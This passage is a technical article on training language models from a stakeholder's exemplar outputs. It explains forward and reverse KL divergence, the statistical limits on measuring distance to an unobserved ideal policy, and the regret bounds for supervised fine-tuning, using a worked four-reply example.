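# Learning a stakeholder's preferences from exemplars: the divergence that cannot be measured and the contrastive objectives used in its place

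## The stakeholder, the ideal policy and the exemplars

Learning preferences from exemplars means training a language model to produce what a particular person or organisation wants, when they can point to good outputs but cannot say what makes them good. For example, a firm may have five quarterly client reports by its best analyst that the partners agree are what a report should be. Asked why, the partners mention clarity and judgement, but a model prompted for clarity and judgement writes much as it did before. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem using fewer than ten examples from one person, because producing a training set of about a thousand is too much work for an individual and searching for a prompt that works is tedious.

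The firm here is the stakeholder, the person or body whose preferences the outputs should satisfy. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a client's quarterly report as its illustration, gives the stakeholder a set of weights on such things as cost, speed and quality. Others may see those weights only in part, and the weights can change over time. ARCANE, which writes preferences as a rubric (a weighted list of criteria), also needs preferences that someone can put into words, but a folder of five reports contains no weights.

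A language model assigns a probability to every possible output y for each prompt x. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written π(y|x). The model builds text from tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens.

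The ideal policy, p(y|x), is the distribution of outputs that the stakeholder would want for each prompt. It is a distribution rather than a single best answer because the stakeholder would accept several different reports on the same quarter and want some of them more often than others. Nobody observes this distribution. An exemplar is an output that the trainer treats as a sample from it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use this setup in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, where they call the ideal policy the "expert policy".

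The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. For a language model, this is strictly every output, because the softmax, the function that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, never returns an exact zero. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and many methods use it as a baseline that the trained model should stay close to. A surrogate is an objective that the trainer can compute and optimises in place of one that nobody can compute, such as the distance to an unobserved ideal policy.

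### Exemplars, comparisons and scores

Besides exemplars, a stakeholder can supply scores and comparisons. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define all three formally in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. A score assigns a value to a single output, in their experiments a whole number from 1 to 10. A comparison returns "better", "worse" or "equal" for a pair of outputs. An exemplar, usually called a demonstration in the literature, is a draw from the expert policy and does not respond to anything the learner has produced. So a stakeholder scores or compares outputs that somebody else chose to show, but has to supply the output when giving an exemplar.

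People find comparisons easier to give than scores. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), comparisons are also less biased and more consistent, because a score depends on a baseline that the judge never states. However, each comparison carries little information, and a model trained on comparisons can attribute quality to the wrong feature.

The literature seems to disagree about the cost of exemplars. Zeng and colleagues call demonstration data typically more expensive than preference data, whereas Shaikh and colleagues found demonstrations an order of magnitude more sample-efficient for an individual than pairwise preferences. Both can be true, since one exemplar takes longer to write than one comparison takes to make, but a person needs far fewer exemplars. The firm's reports already exist, so they cost nothing further. Sun and van der Schaar (2024)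 go further in *InverseRLignment*, claiming that demonstration data always has higher quality and less noise. "Always" is too strong, because quality and noise depend on who provided the demonstrations. Their better argument is that annotators can be very unsure which output in a pair is better when one model wrote both.

Exemplars don't record what the stakeholder turned down. The folder contains neither the analyst's discarded drafts nor the reports she would have refused to sign. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices that reveal a reward, a number for how good an output is. A comparison includes the rejected option. In a demonstration, the person chose from everything they could have done, and Zeng and colleagues note that such models are limited by assuming complete knowledge of those options.

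Absence from the exemplars is therefore weak evidence of dislike. Suppose the firm would want a report built around a table one time in five. Five independent exemplars would then include no such report with probability 0.8^5, or about a third. Methods that need rejected outputs must find them elsewhere. Researchers call the outputs that a method contrasts with an exemplar "negatives". Metz and colleagues, for instance, trained a reward model from demonstrations by pairing each one with random behaviour and labelling the demonstration as better.

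Exemplars also don't show degrees of quality. A reader of the folder can't tell whether the third report is better than the fourth. Under one standard model of choice, quality can be inferred from how often each kind of report appears. In this model, which Zeng and colleagues describe, the probability of choosing an output is proportional to a default probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is a constant. If two outputs have equal default probabilities and one appears twice as often, its reward is higher by β ln 2. But Shaikh and colleagues and Metz and colleagues define the expert policy as the one that maximises expected reward. Such a policy produces only outputs that tie for best, so their frequencies don't reflect differences in quality. Any degrees of quality that a method infers from exemplars therefore come from its assumptions about the chooser.

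### Forward and reverse KL

A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a direction. With the ideal policy p and the model π, for one prompt and summing over all outputs y:

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / π(y) ]

Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / p(y) ]

The fraction inside each logarithm is a density ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under one distribution than under the other. Forward KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the stakeholder wants, so it is large when the model misses some of them. Reverse KL averages over the outputs the model produces, so it is large when the model produces outputs the stakeholder does not want. With natural logarithms, both divergences are measured in nats.

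One small example will illustrate all the methods that follow. Suppose a prompt has only four possible replies. Reply A opens with the conclusion, B opens with the main risk, C is built around a table, and D is fluent boilerplate that the firm would never send.

| Reply | Ideal policy | Model | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 ln 3 = 0.3296 | 0.1 ln (1/3) = −0.1099 |
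| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 ln 2 = 0.1386 | 0.1 ln (1/2) = −0.0693 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 ln (0.3/0) = ∞ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.468 nats | infinite |

The forward KL is 0.468 nats, all of it from B and C, which the model produces too rarely. Reply D contributes nothing, although the model gives it probability 0.3. Aboulalaâ notes that forward KL places no penalty on probability where the target has none. That is true of each term separately, but it can mislead, because probabilities sum to one and any probability on D leaves less for the other replies. A model with 0.3 on D minimizes its forward KL by splitting the remaining 0.7 in the ideal proportions, which gives ln (1/0.7), or 0.357 nats. So about three quarters of the 0.468 comes indirectly from D, and the rest comes from dividing the 0.7 badly among A, B and C.

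The reverse KL is infinite only because the ideal policy gives D a probability of exactly zero. That zero would make the reverse KL infinite for every softmax model, good or bad, since all of them give D some probability. If the ideal policy instead gave D a probability of 0.001, taken from A, the reverse KL would drop to 1.53 nats, while the forward KL would barely change, to 0.462. With a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL would be 3.60 nats. The reverse KL therefore depends on exactly how little probability the ideal policy gives D, and five good reports contain no information about that.

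Now take a model that always produces A. Its forward KL is infinite, since it never produces B or C. Its reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is a finite and mild penalty. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, observes that an output to which the model gives zero probability adds exactly zero to the reverse KL. It overstates the case in concluding that a policy can collapse onto a single kind of output without penalty.

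This contrast is why the literature calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates it with a target that has two peaks and a model that can form only one. Under forward KL the model spreads itself across both peaks, and under reverse KL it fits one of them closely. The example depends on the model being limited, because both divergences are zero only when the distributions agree, and a model that could match the target exactly would do so under either one. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that reverse KL is not always mode-seeking. For a nearly flat target it becomes equivalent to forward KL and spreads the model out, although the paper's own experiments with language models found no such spreading on average.

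Reverse KL is also commonly used with the reference policy in place of the ideal one. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π_ref). The trainer can estimate this penalty by sampling from π, because the trainer has both models and can query them for probabilities. Zeng and colleagues at one point call this quantity "forward" KL, so it is safest to check the formula to see which distribution the average is taken over.

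*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates forward KL in a related problem, training reasoning models towards a target distribution that is infeasible to sample from. It computes the approximation within a group of outputs for the same prompt. A trainer working from a stakeholder's exemplars is in the opposite position, with a few samples from the target but no way to compute its probabilities.

### Scores within a group

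Several methods work by group-wise contrast: a loss or an update that compares several outputs for one prompt with one another. The commonest device is the group-relative advantage, from an algorithm named group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the version that Zeng and colleagues give, the current policy produces G outputs for a prompt, a reward function scores them r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of output j is

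Aⱼ = ( rⱼ − mean of r₁ … r_G ) / ( standard deviation of r₁ … r_G )

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits the incentive to change any token's probability by much in one update.

Suppose the group contains one each of A, B, C and D, with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 (dividing by the number of outputs), so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 would give the same advantages. The advantage measures an output's standing within its group, so four poor reports can produce the same update as four excellent ones. If all the scores are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the rewards give the update no direction. A variant, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, subtracts the mean of the other outputs' scores and does not divide by the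 standard deviation. For the first set of scores, it gives 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67.

Reply B has an advantage of zero here, yet the ideal policy produces it three times as often as the model does. The ideal policy specifies how often each output should appear, which a score of the output's quality does not measure.

### When exemplars are not samples from the ideal policy

All of this depends on exemplars being independent samples from the ideal policy, an assumption that can easily fail. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) makes this step explicit by approximating the expert's distribution with the frequencies in the demonstration data.

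A stakeholder may choose as exemplars only the work they are proudest of. If the firm is proudest of reports that open with the conclusion, all five exemplars will be of type A, and the model that fits them best will always produce A. That model omits types B and C, which make up half of what the firm wants, and no test against the five exemplars would reveal the omission. Metz and colleagues select this way deliberately when they simulate demonstrations, running several expert models and keeping the best-performing samples. This is sensible for learning what earns a high reward, but it discards the variation that a distribution-matching method needs.

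Exemplars may also come from several people. If one analyst always writes A and another always writes B, the pooled exemplars suggest an even split, which is neither analyst's ideal. A model that learned this split would disappoint each of them half the time. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that individuals may want different outputs for the same prompt, and that a generic output leaves some of them with extra editing to do. Shaikh and colleagues similarly complain that models in general produce a collective voice that suits no one in particular. Pooling does no harm if the stakeholder is the firm and the firm wants both styles in those proportions, but the pooled reports cannot establish whether it does.

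If the groups are known in advance, the trainer can learn a separate reward for each. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, collect one set of demonstrations for adult readers and another for children, learn a reward from each set, and train a single policy that takes the audience as part of its input. This requires every exemplar to be labelled with its audience. The firm could do the same with its analysts only if it knew who wrote each report.

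## Why the distance to the ideal policy cannot be measured

Exemplars alone are not enough to calculate the KL divergence between a model and the ideal policy in either direction. A trainer can still use them to work out which way to move the model to reduce the forward KL, but not the reverse KL.

### Forward KL is a cross-entropy minus an unknown constant

Writing the logarithm of the density ratio as a difference splits the forward KL in two:

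KL(p ‖ π) = −Σ p(y) ln π(y) − ( −Σ p(y) ln p(y) ) = H(p, π) − H(p)

The first term, H(p, π), is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π(y) over the outputs the stakeholder wants. It is high when the model gives those outputs low probability. The second term, H(p), is the entropy of the ideal policy. It measures how varied the stakeholder's wishes are and is zero if the stakeholder wants only one output. For the four replies, the cross-entropy is 1.498 nats and the entropy is 1.030 nats, so the forward KL is the difference, 0.468 nats.

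Exemplars are enough to estimate the cross-entropy. The trainer computes the model's probability for each exemplar, takes −ln of it, and averages the results. In the example, −ln π is 0.693 for reply A and 2.303 for B or C, so the standard error of the average is 0.36 nats with five exemplars and 0.036 nats with 500.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this estimate is at most F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ), where N is the number of samples and F is the largest value that −ln π(y) can take. The bound shrinks at a good rate, 1/√N, but F can be huge. If a model spreads its probability over the roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens, some text must have a probability of 10^−470 or less, so F is at least 1,082 nats. Guaranteeing the cross-entropy to within one nat at 95% confidence would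 take about 2.2 million exemplars. The actual error depends on how much −ln π varies among the texts the stakeholder wants, and that variation will normally be far less than F.

Without the entropy of the ideal policy, a cross-entropy can't show whether the model is close to that policy or far from it. If the firm wanted only A and B, each half the time, the same model would still have a cross-entropy of 1.498, but the entropy would be 0.693 and the forward KL 0.805. If a firm accepted only one reply, and a model gave that reply a probability of 0.224, the cross-entropy would again be 1.498, and all of it would be divergence because the entropy is zero. If the ideal policy were instead spread over enough replies to have an entropy of 1.498, a model with this cross-entropy would match it perfectly.

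Training doesn't need the entropy, however. H(p) does not depend on the model, so it disappears when the trainer differentiates with respect to the model's parameters:

∇ KL(p ‖ π) = −Σ p(y) ∇ ln π(y)

The gradient is an average, over outputs the stakeholder wants, of a quantity the trainer can compute. Averaging that quantity over the exemplars therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and training by likelihood uses this estimate.

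If the parameters are the scores that go into the softmax, the derivative for each reply is π(y) − p(y), which is 0 for A, −0.2 for B, −0.1 for C and 0.3 for D. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of B and C and lowers the score of D. If the five exemplars are two A's, two B's and a C, the estimated derivatives are 0.1, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, which are noisy but mostly right. The score of D falls even though nobody has labelled D as bad.

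The estimate is unbiased only if the model does not depend on the exemplars. A trainer who keeps reusing the same five exemplars will move the model towards their frequencies (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) rather than the ideal probabilities (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). For the same reason, an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy requires exemplars that the trainer has not trained on.

The entropy also cancels when the trainer compares two models, so the difference between their forward KLs equals the difference between their cross-entropies. McAllester and Stratos derive a lower bound from this. If another model r has a lower cross-entropy than π, the forward KL of π is at least the difference between their cross-entropies. For example, a model that also gives D a probability of 0.3 but divides the rest in the ideal proportions has a cross-entropy of 1.386, so the original model must be at least 0.112 nats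 from the ideal policy. The true distance is 0.468 nats. Exemplars can therefore show that a model is far from the ideal policy, but showing that it is close would require knowing that no other model has a much lower cross-entropy.

### Reverse KL needs the ideal policy's own probabilities

The same split for reverse KL is

KL(π ‖ p) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) ln p(y)

The trainer can estimate the model's entropy, H(π), by sampling from the model, and in the example it is 1.168 nats. Computing the other term requires ln p(y) for outputs that the model wrote. An exemplar doesn't include its probability, and it usually differs from those outputs. Sun and van der Schaar describe this term as always unknown and instead use a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from model outputs.

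Here the unknown does not drop out of the gradient, because the model's probabilities multiply it. With the softmax scores as parameters again, the derivative for reply y is

π(y) × [ ln( π(y) / p(y) ) − KL(π ‖ p) ]

Under reverse KL, the derivative for D is 1.25 if the ideal policy gives D a probability of 0.001, and 2.70 if it gives D a probability of one in a million. Under forward KL, the derivatives are 0.299 and 0.300. Even five hundred exemplars could not reliably distinguish the two ideal policies, yet reverse KL pushes D down more than twice as hard under the second.

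Replacing the ideal policy with the frequencies of the exemplars, as Sun does, leads back to the gradient estimate above for forward KL. For reverse KL, it makes the divergence infinite for every softmax model, because every output outside the folder then has a frequency of zero, as with reply D earlier. The divergence therefore cannot be used to rank models or improve them. It can be infinite even for the ideal policy, because five exemplars will miss reply C about a third of the time.

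The trainer could give every unseen output a small probability to keep the sum finite, but the result would depend on the arbitrary value chosen, as it did for reply D.

### Two ideal policies that fit the same exemplars

The firm has one report for each quarter, so it has one exemplar per prompt. Suppose this quarter's report is of type A. One possible ideal policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. Another, which would fit if the firm likes boilerplate, assigns 0.5 to A and 0.5 to D. Both give the exemplar a probability of 0.5, so we can't use it to choose between them. They assign different probabilities to every other reply. The model's forward KL is 0.468 if the first policy is ideal and 0.255 if the second is. Training should lower the probability of D in the first case and raise it in the second.

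Collecting more prompts does not by itself make the distance measurable. Suppose one stakeholder tosses a coin every quarter to choose between A and B, while another wants A in some quarters and B in the rest, according to a rule that nobody else knows. If no prompt ever repeats and the rule has no visible pattern, their exemplars will look alike, however many there are. The first stakeholder's ideal policy has an entropy of 0.693 nats per prompt, and the second's has zero. A model that gives A and B equal probability therefore matches the first policy exactly but is 0.693 nats per prompt from the second.

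Failing to find the rule does not settle the matter, although finding it would. McAllester and Stratos make a similar point in their conclusion. They cannot rule out that a model more capable than any today would predict the data far better, and they describe a lower bound on entropy as a proof that no such model exists. They therefore find it unsurprising that such proofs are infeasible.

Choosing among policies that fit the exemplars equally well requires something other than the exemplars. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) explains why with a standard example from statistics. Among all distributions, the one that makes a set of samples most likely puts all its probability on those samples, even if they came from a smooth distribution. Statisticians avoid this by allowing only smooth estimates and relaxing the restriction as more data arrive.

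A trainer can assume smoothness across prompts, meaning that similar prompts have similar ideal policies. The five quarters then count roughly as five samples for one prompt, and the coin-tosser becomes the natural explanation for a mixed folder. The trainer can also assume smoothness across outputs, so that a light paraphrase of a good report is about as welcome as the report. Fine-tuning a language model implicitly makes assumptions of both kinds, because it assumes the model can reach the ideal policy through modest changes to its parameters. This restriction to a model class lets the trainer infer something about a sixth report from five, but the trained model's behavior on outputs unlike any exemplar comes from the class and the model's earlier training.

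Some of these assumptions can be tested by comparing the models they lead to on exemplars kept out of training. The assumption whose model has the lower cross-entropy is the better one for forward KL. Paninski warns about a related shortcut in neuroscience, where researchers often measure how much a cell's responses to a single stimulus vary and use the result as the average over all stimuli. This is justified only if the variation is effectively the same for almost every stimulus. A firm that commissioned fifty reports on one quarter to measure its own entropy would likewise be assuming that reports on other quarters vary as much.

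### How many exemplars a measurement would take

If the stakeholder does supply many independent exemplars for a single prompt, those exemplars can in principle break the tie between ideal policies. The question is then how many are needed.

McAllester and Stratos also prove a limit for reverse KL. Their theorem applies when someone knows the first distribution in a KL divergence completely and has N samples from the second. A trainer is in this position, knowing the model and having samples from the ideal policy. A lower bound on the divergence is distribution-free if it holds with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the two distributions are. For N ≥ 2, any such bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The lower bound can therefore be at most 1.61 nats with five exemplars and 6.91 nats with a thousand. A lower bound of 100 nats would take about 3 × 10^43 exemplars.

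A second stakeholder might agree with the first except that, one time in N, she wants a random output from the model. Her ideal policy then gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that the model gives it, so the density ratio π/p never exceeds N, and the model's reverse KL from her ideal policy is at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that none of her N exemplars is one of these random outputs, and then her exemplars look exactly like the first stakeholder's. A method that often reported more than ln N for the first stakeholder would therefore be wrong about the second too often to keep its guarantee.

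Exemplars cannot give a finite upper bound on reverse KL either. They cannot rule out an ideal policy that gives zero probability to something the model sometimes writes, and in that case reverse KL is infinite.

The ln N limit does not apply to lower bounds on forward KL, where the trainer knows the second distribution and can certify a large value by comparing the model with a rival. An upper bound is harder because it needs a lower bound on the ideal policy's entropy, and McAllester and Stratos prove a separate limit on such bounds. A distribution-free lower bound on entropy, computed from how often outputs repeat in N ≥ 50 samples, is at most ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k, for any k ≥ 2. With a thousand exemplars and k = 100, this limit is 19.1 nats. If the ideal policy had an entropy of 100 nats (one nat per token over a hundred tokens) and the model had a cross-entropy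 of 120, the true forward KL would be 20, but a thousand exemplars could guarantee only that it was below about 101.

McAllester and Stratos's main theorem concerns mutual information, a KL divergence that measures how much one variable reveals about another. With probability at least 0.96, any distribution-free, 99%-confidence lower bound on mutual information computed from N ≥ 50 samples is at most 2 ln N + 5. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that their neural-network estimator needed only polynomially many samples, a claim McAllester and Stratos trace to a misapplied inequality.

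Those results concern guarantees, but common estimates of entropy are also inaccurate when there are few samples compared with the number of possible outcomes. The simplest, called the plug-in estimate, computes the entropy of the observed frequencies. Paninski shows that with m possible outcomes and N samples, its average error lies between −ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) and zero, so it tends to underestimate. It can never exceed ln N, so five different reports give 1.61 nats whether the true entropy is 2 or 200. When N is small compared with m, the estimate also varies little from sample to sample, so repeated estimates agree closely even though they are all wrong. The usual corrections barely help. For a uniform distribution with N far smaller than m, the Miller–Madow correction removes about half a nat of the error and the jackknife about one nat.

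Paninski also proves that no consistent estimator of entropy (one that converges to the true value as the data grow) exists if N grows no faster than m^(1−α) for some α above zero. For an infinite set of outcomes, he cites a theorem by Antos and Kontoyiannis that, for any estimator and any rate, there is a distribution for which the error shrinks more slowly than that rate.

*Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) showed that a number of samples proportional to n/log n is enough to estimate the entropy of a distribution over at most n outcomes to any fixed accuracy. A number proportional to n/log n is also necessary for any fixed error below (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 nats. The proof of necessity constructs two distributions that smaller samples cannot distinguish, one close to uniform on n outcomes and the other close to uniform on half as many. The journal version extends the n/log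 n result to distances between pairs of distributions. For n = 10^470, n/log n is still about 10^467.

Their method depends on repeats. They recount how the naturalist Corbet returned from two years in Malaya having seen 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher could give a partial answer because the pattern of repeats carries information about species not yet seen. Such a method cannot be used on a folder of reports, which has no repeats because nobody writes the same report twice.

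### Estimating the density ratio directly

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, take a route that appears to avoid all this, since it needs only samples from both distributions and no probabilities. It rests on the identity

KL(p ‖ π) = the largest value, over positive functions g, of E_p[ ln g(y) ] − E_π[ g(y) ] + 1

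where E denotes an average over the distribution in its subscript. The maximum is at g = p/π, the density ratio. In the example, the ratios are 1, 3, 2 and 0 (for D, g can only approach zero), so the first average is 0.468, the second is 1, and the total is the correct 0.468. Any other g gives less. Using 2 for B instead of 3 gives 0.447. To estimate the divergence, the trainer replaces both averages with sample averages and searches for the best g. Swapping p and π gives reverse KL.

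The search for g must be limited to a class of functions. Otherwise, if no output appears in both samples, g can be arbitrarily large on the exemplars and almost zero on the sampled model outputs, which makes the estimate infinite. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that the true divergence is finite, that the class contains the true density ratio, and that the class is not too complex. Under these assumptions, and with suitable limits on the size of the functions, the estimate converges to the true value. For the error to shrink like 1/√N, they also require every function in the class to stay between two positive constants.

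Their example of a suitable class is functions on a bounded region of d-dimensional space with more than d/2 derivatives. If the outputs were points in a thousand dimensions, the functions would need more than 500 derivatives. The four-reply example already breaks the conditions, because the ratio for D is zero in one direction and infinite in the other.

McAllester and Stratos's theorem applies the ln N limit to this formula too, though they mention that it might seem to escape the limit. The two papers don't conflict, because assuming that the density ratio never exceeds K means assuming that the divergence is at most ln K, which is a substantial part of what the trainer wanted to find out.

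### What "intractable" covers

The divergence from an ideal policy cannot be measured because the trainer lacks information about that policy. Papers often call the divergence intractable, which suggests a shortage of computing power. Summing over 10^470 texts is impossible, but sampling usually makes the sum unnecessary. If the trainer could sample from the ideal policy and query its probabilities, sample averages would estimate both divergences. The following applies when the trainer has N exemplars and makes no assumptions about the policy they came from.

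| Quantity | What exemplars can supply |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | An estimate whose error shrinks like 1/√N |
| Gradient of forward KL | An unbiased estimate |
| Difference in forward KL between two models | An estimate, since the entropy cancels |
| Value of forward KL | A lower bound from a better rival; no useful upper bound when the entropy is large |
| Value of reverse KL | A certified lower bound of at most about ln N; no upper bound |
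| Gradient of reverse KL | Nothing usable |

"Intractable" is accurate only for the last three rows, and only if the trainer assumes nothing about the ideal policy. The n/log n figure is a worst case, and *Data Amplification* (2019) points out that a distribution concentrated on a small part of its domain may need very few samples. The ideal policy for a stakeholder with narrow tastes could be such a distribution.

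Estimates without guarantees can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on simulated data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, using 128 samples at each training step. A contrastive estimator reached only 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, the maximum its loss allows. The difference between two fitted cross-entropies was 104.2 nats, even when the fitted distributions had the wrong shape. But McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator's settings against the known answer, which a trainer would not have.

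A trainer can also measure a coarser distance if the firm sorts reports into the four types and counts them. There are then only four outcomes, and with 100 exemplars for a prompt, the plug-in entropy is too low by at most 0.03 nats on average. Paninski describes the same strategy for mutual information. Grouping outcomes can only lower the true value of mutual information, and the same holds for KL divergence, so the grouped distance is a lower bound on the full one. It ignores every difference within a type, so a model that wrote only dull reports of types A, B and C, in the right proportions, would have a grouped distance of zero.

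## Training on the exemplars by likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning is the standard way to train a language model on exemplars. It follows the estimated forward-KL gradient by raising the probability of each exemplar, token by token. With N exemplars, the loss is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ln π( token t of exemplar i | prompt i and the tokens before t )

The inner sum is the logarithm of the model's probability for the whole exemplar, so L is the usual estimate of the cross-entropy, averaged over prompts. The cross-entropy differs from the forward KL only by a constant. So with unlimited exemplars and a model class that contains the ideal policy, minimising L gives the ideal policy on every prompt that can occur. In the four-reply example, the lowest possible loss is the entropy, 1.030 nats, and only the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 reach it. A softmax model can get arbitrarily close to these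 probabilities.

### Few exemplars

A model that can assign any probabilities to the replies fits a few exemplars best by copying their frequencies. A set of five exemplars contains no reply C a third of the time. If the five are three A's and two B's, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0, so its forward KL from the ideal policy is infinite.

A softmax model approaches this fit gradually. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of a reply absent from the exemplars is that reply's current probability. This is always positive, so every training step lowers the scores of C and D. The firm wants C one time in five and never wants D, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

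At the start, the estimated derivatives for A, B, C and D are −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The sign is wrong for C but right for B and D, so a small first step still reduces the true forward KL. If training continues until C and D each have a probability of 0.001 and A and B split the rest three to two, the forward KL is 0.88 nats, compared with 0.468 for the untrained model. Stopping early would avoid this, but a held-back exemplar of type A or B would not reveal that C was disappearing. Reports from similar quarters might supply the missing C, if the model generalises from one quarter to another.

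### A model class that is too small

More exemplars don't help if the model cannot represent the ideal policy. Suppose the model always gives tables (C) and boilerplate (D) equal probability. The best fit by likelihood is then 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 each for C and D. One report in ten is boilerplate, because the model cannot give C any probability without giving D the same amount. Minimizing reverse KL would instead drive both C and D towards zero and split the probability between A and B, 0.625 to 0.375, which removes the tables along with the boilerplate.

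This behaviour of forward KL is called mode-covering, or mass-covering. Sun concludes from it that fine-tuning suits closed-ended tasks better than open-ended ones, but the argument applies only to a model too limited for the task.

### Errors that build up over a long output

During training, the model predicts each token after a prefix that the analyst wrote, but when it writes a report, it continues from its own prefix. An odd early choice can make that prefix unlike any exemplar, and the model's next choices may then be worse.

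*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the traditional analysis of this problem. Behaviour cloning means learning to predict an expert's next action from recorded examples, and for a language model it amounts to supervised fine-tuning. Let H be the number of tokens in an output and R the most reward that a whole output can earn. If the model picks a wrong token with average probability ε, an output contains an error with probability at most Hε, and an error reduces the reward by at most R. The regret, the expert's expected reward minus the model's, can therefore be as large as RHε. When every token can earn one unit of reward, R equals H, and the regret can grow with the square of the length.

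If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an error, 63% of 1,000-token reports would contain at least one error. Sun derives a version of the loss that gives more weight to early tokens and suggests it as a guard against this kind of error.

### The case that likelihood is enough

Foster and colleagues show that the squared growth is not inherent in learning from recorded examples. It comes from an analysis that counts wrong tokens. If the trainer minimises the log loss, as fine-tuning does, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

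regret ≤ 8R ln( 2|Π| / δ ) / n

where n is the number of exemplars and |Π| is the number of policies in the model class. The length H does not appear.

In the simplest case, the expert always writes the same text for a given prompt. If the model gives that text probability q, it writes something else with probability 1 − q and then loses at most R, so its expected regret is at most (1 − q)R. Since 1 − q is never more than −ln q, the regret is also at most R times the log loss on the whole text. An average log loss of 0.05 nats per output on new prompts therefore means an average regret of at most 0.05R, regardless of output length.

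The bound requires that the expert be deterministic and belong to Π, and that the total reward lie between 0 and R. It does not depend on H only if ln|Π| does not grow with H. Foster and colleagues expect this to hold for models that use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. If each position had its own parameters, ln|Π| would grow with H and the squared growth would return.

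An ideal policy that wants A, B and C in some proportion is not deterministic. For such experts the bound becomes

regret ≤ c₁ √( σ² ln(|Π|/δ) / n ) + c₂ R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ) / n

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and σ² measures how much the expert's own choices differ in value. When σ² is large, halving the regret takes about four times as many exemplars instead of twice as many. But σ² is zero if everything the expert might write for a prompt is equally good, so a firm that values A, B and C equally escapes the slower rate.

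Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds that cover learners that can ask the expert for corrections during training. Without further assumptions about Π, no such learner improves on likelihood for every class, though one can for particular classes. In their example, the expert's first step is very complicated but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step, so a learner that can ask the expert about the second step needs only a few episodes.

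These results describe how regret scales, but they guarantee nothing for a folder of five reports. Even if Π contained only two policies, it would take 36 exemplars for the deterministic bound at 95% confidence to fall below R, the largest possible regret.

If the class does not contain the expert, length can matter again. Foster and colleagues get a bound that does not depend on length only by assuming that some policy in the class is close to the expert in χ² divergence, which is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the expert writes.

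In their experiments, the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so the learner's class contained the expert. Regret grew with length in the text task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, but not in making a simulated figure walk or playing an Atari game. They attribute the growth to the expert, which has to be a more complex network for longer sequences. As they expected, a measure based on the size of the network's weights rose with length. Reports may well resemble the bracket task, because a long report has more to keep consistent than a short one.

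Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, approach the question from the other side and ask what reinforcement learning could add. They mostly study comparisons. The usual procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn high reward on outputs it samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Swamy and colleagues prove that both give the same policy if three conditions hold:

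- The possible reward models are exactly those obtained by adding up a policy's token log-probabilities.
- Both procedures find their exact optimum.
- The best policy of all lies within the model class.

Their general argument is that a reward model contains only information that was already in the data, and that sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer.

They have a separate result for exemplars. In SPIN, a self-play method, the model's own outputs serve as negatives. Swamy and colleagues show that a version with a linear loss has the same expected gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The extra term in the gradient is an average of ∇ ln π(y) over the model's own outputs, and

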